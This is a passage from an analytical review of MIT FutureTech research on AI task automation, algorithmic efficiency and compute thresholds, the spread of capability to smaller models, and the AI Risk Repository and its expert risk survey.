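In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) come close to answering how much language work a general-purpose model can do as it stands, a question the 2024 paper left open. They wrote one or two realistic examples of each of 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve text. Five language models from a set of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job graded the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

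Across more than 60,000 evaluations, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, just under 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the tasks that involve text). On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

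The title refers to two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve at almost everything together. The two patterns differ in how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. Earlier research by METR, mostly on software tasks, had found a steep decline. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. The researchers conclude that progress is broad and gradual, and that governments have some time to prepare.

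The same data allow a less comforting reading, in which adoption is abrupt even though capability improves gradually. At a given success rate, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 2.7 months, so they reach that rate on ten-hour tasks only about nine months after they reach it on one-hour tasks. If employers automated a type of work once AI got it right 90% of the time, a great deal of work would pass that mark within a year or so, without a sudden jump in any model's ability. In the group's own cost models, firms likewise switch once a threshold is crossed.

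Mertens and colleagues forecast that, if the recent pace continues, the best models will complete these tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the task's length. This fits the reported trend, since a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 that halves every two and a half years would be about 8% by mid-2030. The version they released in March 2026, labeled "Preliminary Findings", was based on about 3,000 tasks. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that its forecast was 80 to 95% by 2029.

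Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as a fast scenario, since limits on computing or slower algorithmic progress could delay the projected improvement. The present success rates may also overstate how well AI can replace workers. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and the graders judged self-contained written answers. In an office, somebody has to give the model the right documents, notice the bad answers and fit the good ones into the rest of the work. Thompson calls this the last mile problem and, according to Krass, told an MIT conference in April 2026 that losing tasks is not the same as losing jobs.

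### The labor market in 2026

*Beyond AI Exposure* called automation gradual in comparison with ordinary job turnover. About 11% of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year from 2017 to 2019, while employers created slightly more. Even if system costs halved annually, the paper projected that automation would remove at most 6 to 8% of the pay for vision tasks in any year. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary of the work by some of the same authors, describes significant disruption at first, as firms automate what is already worthwhile, and slower change after that. Such a forecast is hard to refute with a few years of employment figures.

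*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job displacement in payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. If the gap opened steadily after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell behind by a little under 6% a year. That is slower than the ordinary job destruction that Svanberg and colleagues used as a yardstick, but it is a net shortfall concentrated on people starting their careers, and the change may not seem gradual to them.

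These figures are an imperfect test of FutureTech's claim. ChatGPT came out at about the same time as the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in four decades, which could also explain why firms hired fewer young workers. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that exposure studies have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, and that all of them struggle to separate AI's effects from other changes in the economy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that such studies look at existing occupations, so they can miss jobs that AI creates.

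The 2024 estimate also concerns vision tasks, which make up 1.6% of pay, while the payroll study measures the effects of generative AI. The estimate describes what firms would find profitable, but firms can be slow to automate even when it is profitable, or can stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. A closer test would check which of the 420 vision tasks employers have since automated, and whether those were the ones the model had marked as worth the money.

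## Use in compute governance, legislation and risk management

The FutureTech figure with the clearest role in policy writing is the eight-month halving time from its joint paper with Epoch AI. People who design rules for AI training use it to estimate how quickly those rules will go out of date. The group's influence on legislation is harder to trace. Its catalog of AI risks has named users, though most of the evidence that they use it comes from the group itself.

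### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10²⁶. Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can in principle check it by tracking chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit of this kind. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, rule out data centers that could not support a large training run, and verify what the remaining ones were computing. Scher and Thiergart take the joint paper's estimate as a threefold gain in efficiency each year, add a 1.3-fold yearly gain from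 hardware, and argue that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute. The estimate matters to their argument because slower progress would let inspectors ignore small data centers for longer. The agreement is hypothetical, so the estimate has influenced only a proposal.

Suppose governments set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because they worry about a model that takes that much compute to train. If efficiency triples every year, the same performance takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A developer could then match that model with about 4% of the compute that triggers the rule. Better hardware also reduces the number of chips needed, though not the FLOP count. If the original run took 10,000 chips, about 170 newer ones could match the model's performance in the same training time three years later.

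The largest developers keep using more compute, so more of their models cross a fixed threshold over time. But the threshold also misses a growing number of models that are just as capable as those it was meant to cover.

How fast this happens is quite uncertain. At the slow end of the joint paper's 95% interval, the compute needed after three years would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and governments could review a threshold every few years. At the fast end, it would be 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and they would have to revise the threshold almost constantly.

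Two other papers on enforcement, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), cite the joint paper. The 2026 paper also cites FutureTech's experiments on scale-dependent progress. These are background citations and do not show that any recommendation depended on the work.

### When the advantage of a large budget peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the same rate of progress to ask who will have powerful AI. They imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. One spends 3.57 times as much each year, while the other trains meek models and never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The difference in their pretraining loss after *t* years is

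Δ*L* = *A* × [(*g*_a × *g*_h)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α) − *A* × [(*g*_a × *g*_h × *g*_i)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α).

*C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The yearly growth factors are *g*_a = 2.8 for algorithms, *g*_h = 1.4 for hardware and *g*_i = 3.57 for investment. The constants *A* = 1,070 and α = 0.155 come from published scaling laws. Each term is one developer's loss above the floor, and both shrink toward zero, so the gap between them must eventually close.

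Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the gap is widest:

*t* = ln[ln(*g*_a × *g*_h × *g*_i) / ln(*g*_a × *g*_h)] / (α × ln *g*_i) = ln(2.64 / 1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years.

| Years from the start | Larger developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

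In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, a summary for MIT Sloan, Murray puts the peak of the gap at "roughly five years". The stated parameters imply a different time, but the curve is so flat near the top that the gap at five years is still about nine tenths of its maximum. The date of the peak also depends on the start date. According to the paper, $1,000 was a state-of-the-art budget in 2017, so the gap for that budget would have peaked around 2020.

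The last row of the table is impossible because the larger developer would be spending roughly the world's annual economic output. This does not weaken the argument, because slower growth in spending would only narrow the gap.

A more serious problem is the assumption that both developers gain equally from better algorithms. In FutureTech's own training experiments, published four months later, the gains that did not depend on scale were only about 9% a year. If meek developers get only those gains, while the larger developer gets the full 2.23-fold yearly gain from the same experiments, the formula puts the peak at about 5.6 years and more than doubles the gap. This rough calculation suggests that large developers could keep a substantial advantage for longer than the paper implies.

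People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so the training compute behind the models a user can afford grows even faster, until they can afford to run the best model. The evidence was mixed. Models in a fixed price range had been catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, but models of a fixed size had not clearly done so.

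Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including export controls on chips, may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading. Governments would then have to monitor far more systems or regulate other things, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. The researchers also describe a "governance window", in which a few large organizations are well ahead and can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. Murray passed this advice on to business readers, and MIT News noted a Wired article making a similar case about diminishing returns from the largest models. This coverage is evidence that people heard the argument, but not that a regulator acted on it.

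### Capabilities with and without a ceiling

A year later, the three researchers and two FutureTech colleagues qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes eventually if the measure of performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If the measure has no limit and performance grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has no upper limit and seems to grow much faster than that.

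Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a meek model fails at 8% of tasks and a frontier model at 4%, and their failure rates fall with compute as the loss does in *Meek Models*. About three and a half years later, the rates would be roughly 4% and 1%. The difference in success rates would have narrowed from four percentage points to three, but the frontier model would now complete four times as many tasks per failure as the meek one, up from twice as many. Its advantage would matter less than before to someone who checks every answer, but more to someone who wants to leave an AI agent unsupervised for a week.

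Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the effect of export controls depends on whether a capability has a ceiling. If it does, restricting a rival's chips only delays the rival, provided its hardware and algorithms keep improving, but if there is no ceiling, restrictions can preserve a lasting gap. Some dangerous capabilities probably have a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may matter little, and many cheap models may eventually be able to do the same. Other capabilities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious ceiling.

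This argument is better than the original but less useful to a government that wants a plain answer. The theorems describe the very long run, and the authors accept that frontier models may pull further ahead first. A regulator planning for the next five years still needs an estimate of the timing.

### Compute, technical secrets and open-weight models

The case for compute controls also depends on whether leading developers are ahead because of greater compute or knowledge that others lack. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) investigated this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by comparing 809 models on MMLU-Pro.

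Compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Progress shared across the field was equivalent to only another 7.5-fold increase in compute. Developers' own techniques also improve performance, but they matter more for smaller models. The researchers estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times more efficiently. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold difference between models near the top and bottom of the range.

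The result supports using compute controls to make it hard for a country to lead in AI, but it undermines using them to block older capabilities, which a country without enough chips can probably reproduce with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, much faster than the threefold yearly rate in the verification paper. Some of that saving may depend on compute used to train larger "teacher" models, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of such models as part of a developer's technology. The sample ends in March 2025, and its measure of compute covers pretraining but not later reinforcement learning.

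Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another sign of how quickly capability spreads. Fogelson and colleagues note that developers of these models have matched expensive closed models after a short delay, often less than a year, though they call the evidence on whether the gap is closing sparse and ambivalent. At that pace, if a rule bound only the developers of closed models, a downloadable model would often match theirs in less than a year.

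The short lag between frontier and open-weight models does not prove that meek developers are catching up. A meek developer's investment stays constant, and the companies behind the leading open-weight models are not training them on small, fixed budgets. Their success shows that several well-funded developers can stay close to the frontier. A person who runs a downloaded model on a small budget is closer to what Gundlach and colleagues meant, if that person can afford the hardware. A steady lag in months would not show convergence either, since a follower can stay the same few months behind indefinitely.

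### A citation in Congress

MIT FutureTech reports on its news page that the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which published its report in December 2024, cited its research in "their policy recommendations". The announcement does not identify the research or the recommendation, so it supports at most a claim that the task force used the research as background. Showing influence on the recommendations, which are not law, would require evidence that the members would have written at least one of them differently without the research.

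### The AI Risk Repository

The use of the group's work on risk management is better documented. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out in *The AI Risk Repository* to organize a field in which people use the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

The researchers found 17,288 documents through searches and early suggestions from experts. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned which ones were likely to be relevant, and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more relevant documents. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 31 that qualified. The researchers extracted the risks listed in each document and classified them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an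 AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains.

If a chatbot reveals a patient's address that it memorized in training, for instance, the cause is an AI system, the harm is unintentional, and it happens after deployment. The domain is privacy and security.

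OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* (2024) reported that the database launched with more than 700 risks from 43 taxonomies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) counted over 1,600 from 65, and the March 2026 version has 1,725 from 74. The total grew because the database covers more documents, so the increase does not show that AI has become more dangerous. Many frameworks list the same problems, so the number of distinct risks is far lower than 1,725.

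Slattery and colleagues could classify about 86% of the entries by cause and 87% by domain. Many of the others were too vague or did not describe a risk. The researchers concede that sorting causes into "human" and "AI" is a simplification, because many harms arise from the two interacting. The catalog also has the same gaps as its sources. Only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, a figure that reflects what people had written about more than how much such risks matter.

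The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the FutureTech team that maintains the repository, lists several users on its website. The strongest example is Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says that the repository gave the company a "structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy, and that a related taxonomy of mitigations informed how it organized its controls. The work shaped Credo AI's product, though Eisenberg does not claim that it changed any particular customer's decision. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, uses the repository to classify real incidents. Eisenberg and Madhu Srikumar, who speaks for Partnership on AI, were also contributing authors on the team's later expert survey, so they are not fully independent sources.

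The initiative also reports citations in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which count as background use. It mentions talks at the US standards agency NIST and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a talk is not evidence that the agency adopted anything. The initiative's work with CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, is a more substantial use. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the two groups classified over 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover. Such a map could help a legislature spot gaps, although it cannot show whether a law that mentions a risk does anything to reduce it.

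### The survey of 272 experts

To help risk managers decide where to start, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked the 272 experts in their Delphi study to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

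The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organizations and governments took no additional measures. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With "pragmatic" mitigations, both fell to about 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

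The definition of catastrophe makes these percentages easy to misread. The threshold of $100 billion in damage is far lower than the threshold of a million deaths, since a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. In forecasting tournaments, forecasters gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35% for much larger death tolls by 2030. The scale also has a gap, at least as the paper describes it, because "severe" losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion.

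The ranking is also less precise than it looks. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, and people may choose to study a risk because they already think it is serious. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% of them picked any one risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure, although it ranked 20th by severity.

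Saeri and colleagues are careful to describe the probabilities as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level and note that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Thompson said more bluntly that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. He was comparing opinions about AI with industries that have long safety records. The release also warns against adding the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap.

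Companies could use the survey's numbers to set priorities. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though the team says the bank did not influence the analysis. The team next plans to compare the experts' concerns with the public documents of AI developers and other large companies, to see whether the companies' responses are proportionate to those concerns.
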